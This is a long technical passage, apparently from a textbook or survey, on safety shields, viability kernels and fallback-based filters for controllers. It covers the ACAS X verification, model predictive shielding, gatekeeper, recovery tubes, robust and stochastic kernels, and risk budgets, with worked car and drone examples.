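*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes the classical procedure. The designer models the agent and its environment as a safety game. Solving the game gives the most permissive winning strategy, which lists every action that appears in at least one winning strategy. This is the kernel gate from the theorem, extended to environments that can also make moves. Finally, the designer chooses a safe replacement for each action that isn't on the list.

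A *pre-shield* gives the agent the list of permitted actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose first, then passes the action on or replaces it. At (9, 3), a pre-shield would let the driver hold speed or brake, and a post-shield would replace a request to accelerate with holding speed. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* points out that both come from the same winning strategy, so after computing one, getting the other takes almost no extra computation. A pre-shield is convenient for a program that picks from a menu, but a program that writes free-form commands may have too many possible actions to list.

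In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. They required a shield to be correct and to restrict the agent as rarely as possible. They compute the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, and its guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. This is because the game used to compute the shield treats a state as safe if the rule still holds or if the environment has already done something the model says it can't do. A shield for the car that assumes a parked lorry will stay parked would therefore guarantee nothing if the lorry started to reverse.

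### What a check of ACAS X found

Researchers have compared a real decision system with sets of this kind. ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS, then mandatory on all large passenger aircraft. It is designed to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. When another aircraft (the "intruder") comes too close, ACAS X can give the pilot one of 16 vertical instructions, called *advisories*, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It can also stay silent.

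ACAS X chooses advisories by looking up scores in a large table. An optimisation program computed those scores by weighing the risk of a near-collision against the nuisance of interrupting pilots. The table was not designed to keep aircraft inside a control-invariant set.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out a safe region for each advisory. From any position and speed in that region, a pilot who keeps following the advisory will never have a near-collision. They proved this with a theorem prover, assuming among other things that the intruder aircraft flies in a straight line. In their model, the system may always keep the current advisory, so it always has an advisory it can give.

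A formula that quantifies over all future times was convenient for the proof but too slow for checking a table. A list of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly has been proved equivalent to it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) has since used this pair of formulas as an example of how to transfer a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

They then tested all 648.6 billion grid points in the table. With a pilot who takes three seconds to respond, the table's choice failed at 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, even though another advisory would have passed. The remaining 97.7% include points where no advisory passed, so not all of them were safe.

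In one of the failures, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they will cross altitudes while still far apart horizontally. Instead, the table issues an advisory not to climb. The aircraft levels off, and the intruder comes down on top of it about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the ACAS X team then began improving.

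Issuing no advisory could also be dangerous. ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second, so Jeannin and colleagues counted issuing none as safe only if some advisory would still be safe one second later, whatever the pilot did in the meantime (within limits on acceleration). At one point in the table, the intruder is 1,000 feet above and 150 feet away horizontally, descending fast. ACAS X issues no advisory, although an immediate instruction to descend would prevent a near-collision. If the pilot climbs during the next second, even the strongest available descent can no longer prevent it.

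The designers of ACAS X objected that the test was too strict, because early in an encounter there is often time to begin with a mild advisory and strengthen it later if necessary. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore introduced a weaker requirement in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). An advisory is *safeable* if it is already safe or if later advisories can still make it safe, which means that it leads to a recoverable state.

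The test calculates the highest and lowest paths the aircraft could take while the pilot follows the first advisory for a fixed time. Neither path may lead to a near-collision during that time. When the time is up, either the strongest advisory in the same direction must be safe forever from the end of one path, or the strongest advisory in the opposite direction must be safe forever from the end of the other. The first requirement alone is a fixed lookahead, and the paper calls flying on that basis "inherently unsafe". The second ensures that a safe advisory is still available when the lookahead ends.

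The safeable test removed most of the alarms. For each of the 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration that the researchers tried, between 14.8 and 15.5 billion points failed the strict test, which they ran only on the roughly 196 billion points where ACAS X had previously been silent. Between 32 and 899 million points failed the safeable test, at most 0.14% of the whole table. Most of the original alarms therefore concerned advisories that would have needed correcting but could still have been corrected.

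The remaining failures are more worrying. In one example, both aircraft are descending and closing slowly, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent, which is already 2,000 feet per minute. ACAS X can request at most 2,500 feet per minute, so it can strengthen the advisory only slightly, and by the time it could reverse the advisory, it is too late to climb clear. Starting with "do not descend" would have left the pilot a way to avoid the other aircraft.

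A failure in this test doesn't prove that a collision would follow, because the test considers only one follow-up, fixed in advance, whereas ACAS X can choose its next advisory based on what the pilot has done. A pass is also limited, because the researchers assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds and checked only the grid points. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between these points, which can make an advisory the best choice even if it isn't the best at any neighbouring point. The researchers describe the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification.

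Jeannin and colleagues also proved that there is no near-collision if every advisory is safeable, but they stated only informally, without proof, that the system can always find another safeable advisory when the first one runs out. Control invariance supplies this missing part. Without it, a gate could check every action correctly and still reach a state where it has no action to admit. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later proved a result of this kind for a series of models in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. If certain conditions hold at the start, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision, even in models where the intruder changes course. The conditions include a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

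Jeannin and colleagues talked with the developers of ACAS X about three ways to build the safe regions into the system. Two would change the scores to discourage advisories outside the safe regions. The third was a gate that would check the final advisory and replace it if it failed the check. They thought the gate gave the strongest guarantee, as long as the model's assumptions held, but it would have required an extra component.

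## Using a fallback policy in place of the kernel

The safeable test for ACAS X passed an advisory if a follow-up fixed in advance would keep the aircraft apart for ever, so it did not need the kernel of the whole encounter. Any gate can work this way by admitting an action only if a *fallback policy*, a fixed and trusted way of acting such as braking hard, would still work afterwards.

### The check and its proof

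The designer chooses a fallback policy and a *terminal set* T, a subset of K in which a known rule can keep the system for ever. For the cell-world car, the fallback brakes at every step, and T contains the states in which the car has stopped without hitting the lorry.

A *verified plan* from a state is a finite list of actions that keeps the system in K and ends in T. The gate always stores one. When the driver proposes an action u in state x, the gate takes these steps:

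1. It calculates the next state, x' = f(x, u).
2. It simulates the fallback from x' for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated path stays in K and reaches T, the gate admits u and stores the fallback's actions as its new plan.
4. Otherwise it rejects u and carries out the first action of the stored plan. If that plan is empty, it follows the rule for T.

If the driver at (9, 3) proposes to hold speed, the next state is (6, 3). Braking from there leads to (4, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 0), so the gate admits the action. If the driver proposes to accelerate instead, the next state is (5, 4). Braking from there leads to (2, 3), (0, 2) and a crash, so the gate rejects the action. Both decisions are correct, and the gate makes them without using the formula v(v − 1)/2.

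If the gate starts with a verified plan, the system never leaves K. To prove this, we show by induction that the gate has a verified plan at every step. Suppose it has the plan u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ from the current state.

- If the gate admits a proposal, it has just verified a plan from the next state.
- If it rejects the proposal, it carries out u₀. The rest of the list, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁, is then a verified plan from the next state, because it follows the rest of the same path.
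- If the list is empty, the system is in T. The rule for T keeps it there, and the empty list is still a verified plan.

Every state with a verified plan is in K, which completes the proof. The proof also shows that these states form a control-invariant set, so the gate is another case of the theorem in the last section. The set S is now the set of states with a verified plan, and nobody has to write it down.

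Simulating a fallback for 100 steps takes 100 evaluations of f, so the method can handle systems that are far too large for a grid. The simulation can also use obstacles the sensors have just found, while a precomputed kernel would need the position of every obstacle as part of the state. Bastani points out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) that the gate can have a time limit and reject any proposal it has not finished checking by then. This is safe because the stored plan remains available.

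### Where the plan has to end

Without a terminal set, the check is only a fixed lookahead, and the third case of the proof fails. If the fallback only has to stay in K for two steps, the gate admits the acceleration from (9, 3) to (5, 4). Every new proposal then fails the check, so the gate follows its stored plan to (2, 3) and (0, 2). The plan is now empty, but the car is still moving. The system is in K but not in T, and there is no rule for keeping it safe from there.

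T can be small, as long as there is a proof that the system can stay safe when it starts in T. Bastani builds T from *equilibrium points*, which are states that some action leaves unchanged, such as a walking robot standing upright. Some equilibria are unstable, such as a pole balanced on a cart, which falls over after the slightest push. Bastani therefore surrounds each unstable point with a region in which a standard feedback controller provably keeps the system balanced. He finds the region with sum-of-squares methods, which are manageable here because the region only has to cover the neighbourhood of one point.

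He also lists a hovering quadcopter as an equilibrium. That is correct if the state contains only position and motion. If the state also includes battery charge, hovering changes it at every step, and the drone eventually has to land. Similarly, halting, the obvious fallback for a software agent, works only if a halted agent breaks no rule.

### Simplex and predictive filters

Engineers used trusted fallbacks long before they used them to supervise neural networks. In 1998, Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described the *Simplex architecture* for safely upgrading control software while the system is running. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes Simplex as separating an unverified controller that performs well from a verified backup controller. A monitor lets the new controller run while the state is well inside a region where the backup is known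 to work, and switches to the backup before the state leaves that region. In the basic design, engineers work out the region in advance. The methods described next replace much of that work with prediction while the system runs.

The predictive safety filter from the last section searches for a plan instead of simulating one fixed fallback, so it can find escapes that the fallback would miss. Its guarantee depends on *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the search has a solution now, it will have one at the next step too.

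Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, place a weaker condition on T. From any state in T, a known controller must keep the system in K forever, but the system may leave T. The old plan, extended by one action, may therefore end outside T, and the search for a full-length plan can fail. When it does, their filter looks for a plan one step shorter, which must exist because the rest of the old plan is one. If the search fails again at the next step, the filter accepts a plan two steps shorter than full length, and so on. If it finds no full-length plan in the meantime, the system reaches T and the known controller takes over.

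All this assumes that the system moves as the model predicts. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that even small deviations can leave the filter without a solution. They add a second search that can relax the constraints, so it always has a solution. This search steers the system back towards states where the original search works, though the system may violate constraints on the way.

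### Model predictive shielding and backup barrier functions

Bastani's *model predictive shielding* is the four-step procedure above with a learned policy as the proposer. The fallback can also be a neural network, trained to bring the system to rest. The method requires no proofs about this network, because the gate simulates what it would do before relying on it. A badly trained fallback fails this check more often, so the gate rejects more proposed actions but is no less safe.

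Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to travel to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9°) of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy obeyed the limit without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe. The shielded policy stayed safe at both lengths, but it travelled less far than the learned policy in the short runs. When Bastani removed the trained fallback and kept only the rule for T, the cart stayed safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave T.

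The proof requires exact knowledge of f, and the part that computes T requires f to be a polynomial. The cart's equations are not polynomial, so Bastani used a close approximation and acknowledged that the guarantee does not strictly hold in such cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) lists the assumption of known, deterministic dynamics among the method's main limitations.

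Another weakness is that the fallback ignores the task, so a robot that brakes whenever the gate rejects a proposal may make little progress. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore uses a planner to choose the replacement action. The planner searches for actions that advance the task, but considers only those that lead to states from which the original fallback still works.

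*Backup barrier functions* use the fallback without handing control to it. The function h(x) is the smallest safety margin along the simulated fallback path from x, including the margin by which the path ends inside T. For the cell-world car, simulated braking gives h = d − v(v − 1)/2, which worked as a barrier in the last section. The filter then uses h like any other barrier function. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that in continuous time the barrier condition should hold at every point along the predicted path, but programs check it at only finitely many points.

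### The cost of a poor fallback

Bastani calls a state "recoverable" if his fallback policy reaches T safely from it. These are usually only some of the states from which safety is possible. A gate built on a poor fallback is sound, but it blocks actions that lead to states from which another policy could stay safe.

Suppose the car's fallback holds speed for one step before braking, to imitate a driver's reaction time. It then needs v(v + 1)/2 cells to stop, which is ten cells at speed 4 instead of six. With d up to 15 and v up to 4, the car has 70 recoverable states, and this fallback works from 60 of them. The gate has to store its plan because a fresh simulation, run after the car has already waited one step, would wait again and might crash, while the stored plan goes on to brake.

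The loss can be larger when the fallback heads for the wrong place. Suppose the drone with ten units of charge has a second landing pad eight cells from its base. The fallback lands if the drone is over a pad and otherwise flies back to base. After five cells, the drone has just enough charge to return. Flying on would make the fallback fail, so the gate blocks it, even though the second pad is only three cells away and the drone has five units left.

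### Searching for a later switch

The designer could fix this by writing a better fallback, such as "fly to the nearest pad". The *gatekeeper* algorithm instead keeps the old fallback and varies when it takes over. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou published the algorithm for robots in 2023. It shares only its name with the gatekeeper that ARIA planned for AI systems.

gatekeeper simulates the system's main policy for a time T_S and the fallback after that. It tries many values of T_S up to some horizon and keeps the longest one for which the whole path stays in K and ends in T. If that time is greater than zero, the main policy stays in control. For the drone after five cells, flying on for three more steps leads to the second pad with two units left, where the fallback lands. gatekeeper therefore lets the drone continue. The proof by induction still works, because "continue for three steps, then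 fall back" is a verified plan like any other.

Model predictive shielding tries only one value of T_S, a single step. Kim and colleagues point out that this makes it a special case of gatekeeper, which admits the main policy's action in every state where shielding does. To search over longer values of T_S, gatekeeper must either predict what the main policy will do for several steps or be able to carry out those steps itself. This is realistic when the main policy is a planner that publishes its route. If only the next action is known, gatekeeper can try only a single step and behaves like shielding.

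Kim and colleagues first compared the methods on a *planar double integrator*, a point in a plane whose controls set its acceleration. Its state has two position variables and two velocity variables, and its acceleration is at most 0.5 metres per second squared along each axis. It must avoid a disc centred on the origin. The main policy steers the point to the line y = 2, and the fallback steers it to y = −2 and keeps it there. As a reference, they computed the kernel by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and looked at the slice where the point moves right at 2 metres per second.

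From many positions the point can pass the disc safely on its present course, but switching to the fallback policy early would send it into the disc. Even at full acceleration, crossing from one line to the other and stopping there takes 5.7 seconds, during which a point that keeps its forward speed travels 11 metres. Shielding and the backup barrier filter reject many positions where the point could pass the disc first and fall back later. Because gatekeeper accepts these positions, it lets the main policy run without intervention in a visibly larger part of the kernel.

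Two further simulations measured the effect on a task. In one, a robot had to get down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway and twice as fast as the robot repeatedly came through. The robot's fallback was to hide in a pocket at the side. In the other, a car was driving in a clear motorway lane, and its fallback was to cross a lane of traffic into an empty one.

| Result (average of five runs) | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
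|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: time under the main policy | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | no | no | yes |
| Motorway: time under the main policy | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |

In the hallway, the first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot entered the pocket once, let the obstacle pass and went on to the goal. Gatekeeper took about 11 milliseconds per decision when it tried the switching times one after another, and 1.3 when it tried them in parallel, the same as shielding.

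These results probably overstate gatekeeper's advantage. Panagou helped to develop it and is an author of the review, and in each scenario the main policy has a safe way forward at moments when the fallback is awkward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper does little better than shielding when the horizon is short or the set of switching times is coarse, and that a poor fallback can hide its advantage completely. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) analyzes the same dependence mathematically and bounds how far gatekeeper's path can be from the best one.

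### Recovery tubes

Berrueta and colleagues replace the simulated fallback with a formula. They start from a reference path that a trusted controller, the *recovery mode*, can follow, such as a cautious line round a racetrack. They then look for a way of measuring distance from the path, combining errors in position, speed and so on, such that the recovery mode always shrinks this distance L at some minimum rate γ. If the system switches to the recovery mode at time τ, then

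L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) L(τ)

The *recovery tube* contains the states within a distance r of the path. The designer has to check beforehand that the tube lies in the safe set, that the recovery mode never requires more than the motors can deliver inside it, and that the distance shrinks. While the system runs, the monitor only has to evaluate L. At the tube's edge, the recovery mode reduces the distance at a rate of at least γr, so a disturbance that increases it more slowly than that cannot push the system out.

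The monitor uses the system's predicted path under the main controller to find the first moment at which it would leave the tube. Any switch up to that moment is safe. An optimiser chooses when to switch based on how far the system is from the reference path, how much a switch would help and how abrupt it would be. A poor choice makes the handover clumsy but doesn't affect safety. If the measured state reaches the edge of the tube earlier than predicted, the system switches immediately.

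The stricter rule forbids paths that leave the tube and come back later, although gatekeeper might accept them. Flying on to the second landing pad is such a path, since the drone's fallback fails in the sixth and seventh cells. An advantage of the stricter rule is that a wrong prediction can't leave the system where the recovery mode no longer works.

The title *Recoverability, Not Invariance* overstates the contrast. The tube is an invariant set, because the system never leaves it once the recovery mode takes over, and the proof that it withstands disturbances uses Nagumo's condition. Berrueta and colleagues say in the text that they move the requirement of invariance from the main controller to the recovery mode. The benefit is that nobody needs an accurate model of an aggressive or learned controller. But Simplex and model predictive shielding do the same, and Berrueta and colleagues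 acknowledge that backup methods in general make this move. Their paper adds a guaranteed rate of recovery, a test that takes little computation and a way to schedule the switch.

#### Comparison with an exact kernel

Berrueta and colleagues built a two-variable system whose kernel can be found with algebra, to see how much of the kernel a tube can cover. In suitable coordinates z, the system drifts away from the origin at a rate of 8z. The controls can cancel this drift and hold the state in place only inside a certain rounded box. A state outside the box drifts away whatever the controls do, so the box is the kernel.

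The search for a large tube ended with one that covered 82.9% of the kernel's area. It was more than twice the size of the initial tube but only 4.7% larger than the best ellipse in the original coordinates, so bending the tube into a more complicated shape added little area. The tube was also 31.7% larger than the set accepted by a backup barrier function with a 1.25-second horizon. But the barrier function's set matches the tube's size at a horizon of 2.3 seconds, and by the paper's formula it approaches 94% of the kernel as the horizon grows. The tube's advantage is therefore its speed, since testing a state takes one evaluation and no simulation.

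#### Drone and racing car

In the drone simulations, a quadcopter had to fly past an obstacle whose exact size was not given. The main controller followed a fast path planned for a ball of radius 0.3 metres, and the recovery mode followed a path planned for a radius of 0.8 metres. The real obstacle was always between these sizes.

| Method | Flights without a collision | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|
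| Standard barrier function | 0 of 20 | – |
| Backup barrier function | 20 of 20 | 6.7 s |
| Recovery tube | 20 of 20 | 5.2 s |

The standard barrier function collided every time because the researchers had given it the small ball to avoid. Any gate would fail this way if K were wrong. The comparison with the backup barrier function is more informative, because both methods used the same two controllers. Even so, the tube allowed a deviation of at most 8 centimetres from the recovery path, and no flight left its tube, so the drone stayed close to the cautious path throughout. The time saved seems to come mostly from not blending the commands of two controllers, and the result is weak evidence about how boldly a certified drone could fly.

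Berrueta and colleagues ran a real, full-size IndyNXT car at up to 20 metres per second on a wet track, with an aggressive line as the main mode and a conservative line as the recovery mode. The tube allowed up to 1.41 metres of sideways error when that error was not changing. In one corner, the monitor predicted that the car would pass its limit in 1.68 seconds and scheduled a switch after 0.75 seconds. The car made eight such recoveries in the 30-minute run. A combined measure of sideways error and its rate of change was between 0.25 and 0.80 before the switches and below 0.09 after every recovery.

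Eight successes are encouraging, but they can't establish the certificate's assumption that the recovery mode pulls the car back at the promised rate regardless of grip. The theorem also covers only a single switch into the recovery mode. The car had to return to the aggressive line between recoveries, and the paper lists a certified way of doing so as future work. A gate that checks every proposal avoids this problem because it can hand control back as soon as a proposal passes.

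### Ground collision avoidance

In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with a fallback of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It protects pilots who black out in a hard turn or lose track of where the ground is. The fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If waiting any longer would bring that path too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

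The system has to simulate the manoeuvre instead of using a minimum height, because a height that is ample in one situation can be fatal in another. By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 30° and 200 metres per second loses 140 metres while it pulls out at that force. If it is upside down and takes two seconds to roll upright first, it loses another 200 metres.

Because the system waits until the last moment, it rarely interrupts a pilot who is flying low on purpose. It works like model predictive shielding with a human as the proposer, except that its terminal set is weaker than the theorem requires, because an aircraft can't climb forever and there may be a higher mountain beyond the terrain the system has checked. The design relies on the pilot being able to fly again by the end of that terrain, or on the system having room for another recovery.

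## Disturbances, hidden state and chance

A fallback that works in simulation can still fail on the road. The simulation gives one exact next state for each action and assumes that the gate has the correct starting state, but roads can be slippery and sensor readings can arrive late. The designer may know that these effects stay within certain bounds, or only how likely they are, and the two cases lead to different guarantees.

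### The robust kernel

Let w be the disturbance at a given step and W the set of values it can take, so that the next state is f(x, u, w). The *robust kernel* is the largest subset R of K with this property:

for every x in R, there is an action u such that, for every w in W, f(x, u, w) is in R

A gate that uses R admits an action only if every state it could lead to is in R. The proof for the ordinary kernel gate also applies here, with "every possible next state" in place of "the next state".

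Suppose the cell-world car is on a slippery road, where each step at positive speed can cost one extra cell. Braking from speed 4 takes the car through speeds 3, 2 and 1, which now use up to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 cells instead of 6. In general, a car with speed v of at least 1 is in the robust kernel exactly when

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 + (v − 1)

At speed 10, the requirement rises from 45 cells to 54.

In continuous time, Nagumo's condition has to hold for every disturbance. Pordal and colleagues require that no disturbance of size at most 1 can make their drone's velocity point out of the ellipsoid. They call the robust kernel simply the "viability kernel", so readers may need to check which kernel the term refers to in a given paper.

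The definition also lets w take any value in W at every step, whatever happened earlier. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) describes this as a strong assumption, but it allows a program to compute the kernel one step at a time. If there is only one icy patch on the whole trip, and it can add one cell to the car's stopping distance, the car needs only seven cells at speed 4. The robust kernel still requires nine, because it allows for a new patch at every step. The designer can remove the two extra cells by adding a flag to the state that records whether the car has passed the patch.

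### Who moves first

In the definition, "there is an action" comes before "for every disturbance", so one action has to work against all disturbances. If the order were reversed, the controller could choose a different action for each disturbance, which is easier.

*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2010) uses a small system to show how much this can matter. A number x must stay at −1, 0 or 1. At each step the controller adds −1 or 1 to x, and the disturbance adds −1, 0 or 1.

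The controller can keep x in range forever from any of the three states if it sees the disturbance before choosing its step, but if it has to choose first, it can't guarantee safety from any of them. At 0, a step in either direction may meet a disturbance in the same direction, which takes x to 2 or −2. At 1, moving left may lead to 0, where safety can't be guaranteed, and moving right may lead to 2. The same argument applies at −1 with the directions reversed, so the robust kernel is empty. If the controller can also add 0, all three states become recoverable again, because it can always choose the step that cancels x, and the next state then equals the disturbance.

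The model should give the gate information in the same order as the real system does. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* uses a safety game in which the environment moves first and the shield observes that move before checking an action. This order is right for a pedestrian whom the car can detect stepping off the kerb, but wrong for a gust of wind that arrives after the command. If the model treats the gust as visible before the action is checked, the computed kernel could include additional dead ends.

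Over many steps, the controller usually learns each disturbance from its effect and can then respond. A plan fixed in advance can't. In the system with three options, a controller that reacts keeps x in range forever, but no fixed list of actions is guaranteed to keep it there for even two steps. A gate that stores a fallback plan therefore usually has to store a policy rather than a list of actions, and check it along every path the disturbances could produce.

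### When the bound is wrong

Suppose the slippery car is at (9, 4), just inside the robust kernel, and the next step costs two extra cells instead of the assumed maximum of one. Braking takes the car to (4, 3), where it needs five cells for a guarantee, so no action passes the gate's check.

The car may still stop, because it now crashes only if it moves an extra cell on both of the next two steps. But the gate needs a rule for when no action passes, and for the car that rule should be to brake. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* reports a similar situation in a driving simulator. Errors from the coarse grid sometimes left the shield with no admissible action, but the car never violated the safety rule, and with a record like that a wrong bound can go unnoticed for a long time.

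Choosing a very large bound to be safe has its own cost. Take the drifting machine, whose error doubles at every step and which the controller can correct by up to ½, and add a disturbance of up to b:

x' = 2x + u + w

The kernel originally ran from −½ to ½. With the disturbance it runs from −(½ − b) to ½ − b, as long as b is at most ¼. At b = ¼ it still covers half its original range, but for any larger b it is empty, so a slightly more cautious bound on the disturbance can remove the guarantee entirely. The kernel is empty because the disturbance can then always push the machine at least b away from its correct setting, and from there the correction is too weak to stop the error growing.

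### Hidden state

In this example, the car can also steer. At (5, 4), it is one cell too close to the lorry to stop on a dry road, but it can still swerve into the lane on either side. A second lorry blocks one of those lanes, and the driver can't see which because of fog. Both possible states are recoverable, because swerving into the clear lane would save the car. But the driver has no safe choice, because no single action works in both states. At (6, 4), braking would work wherever the second lorry is.

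A gate that acts on the more likely state may be acting on the wrong one. To guarantee safety, it has to track the set B of all states consistent with its past observations and actions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives the rule for updating B. After an action and a new observation, the new set contains every state that could be reached from some state in B by that action and could have produced that observation.

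The kernel can then be defined for sets of states instead of single states. A set B is recoverable if it lies inside K and some action leads to another recoverable set whatever the gate observes next. The same elimination procedure works, but it removes sets instead of states.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proves that when a guarantee has to be certain, it depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is. A blocked lane with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one with an even chance. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) adds that every subset of a recoverable set is recoverable, because ruling out possibilities can't hurt. But merging two recoverable sets may produce a set that is not recoverable, as in the example of the driver in the fog.

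The main obstacle is the number of sets, since the cell-world car with speeds up to 4 has 80 states but about 10²⁴ sets of states. Sometimes the worst state in the set is obvious, and the gate can check that one alone. For example, if the distance sensor can be wrong by one cell, the gate only needs to check the reading minus one, because a car that can stop in a given distance can also stop in a longer one.

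A set can also be recoverable because the agent will get useful information later. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the payment went through, sending it again breaks the rule against paying twice. If it didn't, doing nothing means missing the deadline. In both cases, the agent can safely look up the account's recent transactions to find out whether the payment went through, provided it does so while there is still time to pay.

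### Delay

Suppose the car receives each command one step late. On a dry road at speed 4, it needs 6 free cells if the pending command is to brake, 10 if it is to hold speed, and 15 if it is to accelerate. Distance and speed no longer fully describe the state, so the gate must also check the pending command.

If other things can move during the delay, the gate again has to consider a set of possible states. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* starts from the last state the shield received and works out every state that the actions sent since then could have led to. The shield allows a new action only if it is safe in all of those states.

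Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, who wrote that paper, tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, using half-second steps. They assumed that a pedestrian can move one metre per step, so with a three-step delay the pedestrian may be three metres from where the car last detected them. The shield braked earlier as the delay grew. At a junction with another car, it also switched on and off several times in one approach because it responded to worst cases that often didn't happen. It avoided a collision in every junction scenario they tried. Computing the shield for the pedestrian took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay.

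When several replacement actions are safe, the shield can favor those that lead to states that tolerate more delay. *Towards Responsible AI* defines a state's *controllability* as the longest delay under which the state is still safe.

In software, the delay often falls between checking an action and executing it. A gate might approve a withdrawal just before another program empties the account. The designer can lock the account until the withdrawal finishes, or have the gate approve the withdrawal only if it would be safe whatever could happen to the account in the meantime.

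### Safe with a given probability

Some disturbances have no useful bound. A gust of wind modelled by a bell curve can be of any strength, and a gate that had to guarantee safety against every gust would never let the drone fly. Doyen and De Lara instead require the system to stay safe for a fixed number of steps T with probability at least β. Their *stochastic viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy meets this requirement.

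To compute it, let Vₜ(x) be the highest achievable probability of staying in K from step t to step T, starting from x. For x in K,

V_T(x) = 1

Vₜ(x) = maxᵤ E[Vₜ₊₁(f(x, u, w))]

and for x outside K the value is 0 at every step. E is the average over the disturbance, weighted by probability. The computation works backwards from T, and x is in the kernel if V₀(x) is at least β.

Suppose the slippery car has a 10% chance of travelling an extra cell on each step at positive speed, independently of the other steps. Braking is still the best policy, and from speed 4 the car takes three moving steps to stop.

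| Free cells at speed 4 | Extra cells the car can afford | Chance of stopping in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | already too close | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 72.9% |
| 7 | 1 | 97.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 9 | 3 | 100% |

For example, braking from (7, 4) leads to (4, 3) with probability 0.9 and to (3, 3) with probability 0.1. The chances of stopping in time from those states are 99% and 81% respectively, so the overall chance is 97.2%. The car needs seven cells at β = 95%, eight at β = 99% and nine at β = 100%. The robust kernel also requires nine. Doyen and De Lara note that the β = 100% kernel and the robust kernel coincide whenever there are countably many sequences of disturbances and each has a positive probability.

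The recursion assumes that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, and its results can be badly wrong if they are not. Suppose instead that the whole road is icy with probability 10%, and that on an icy road every moving step uses up an extra cell. Each moving step still has a 10% chance of using up an extra cell, but from (8, 4) the car now crashes 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. The nine-cell requirement doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the probabilities. To correct the calculation, the designer has to add the road's condition to the state, and the gate may then have to treat it as hidden.

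### How small risks add up

A gate that limited the chance that each action causes a violation at the next step would be another form of the next-state check. On a dry road, it would admit the fatal acceleration to (5, 4), which has no immediate risk.

A system that avoids dead ends and keeps the risk of each step small can still be likely to fail, because small risks compound over many steps, as small errors in a world model do. If the risk of failure is 0.001 at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

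One fix is to set smaller risk limits for each step that add up to the total risk the designer will accept. A total of 5% split equally over 1,000 steps allows 0.005% per step. The total limit holds even if the steps are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

Goodall combines such limits with a fallback policy. At step t, the gate admits an action only if the chance that the fallback would fail afterwards is at most εₜ. Suppose the system starts where the fallback cannot fail. Any later failure then has a most recent admitted action before it, and the chance of a failure following the action admitted at step t is at most εₜ. The total risk is therefore at most ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …

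Setting the same limit for every step is simple, but Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, call it typically too conservative. Many steps need almost none of their allowance, and a later step that needs more can't use what is left over.

### A risk budget in the state

The other repair is to carry the remaining allowance forward as part of the state. Suppose the system may fail with probability at most b from now on, and the next action has an immediate risk r. If the system survives the step, its new budget is

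b' = (b − r)/(1 − r)

An action with a 1% risk reduces a budget of 5% to about 4.04%. Goodall and Belardinelli warn against also subtracting the risk of all later steps, because the gate would then subtract the same risk again at those steps.

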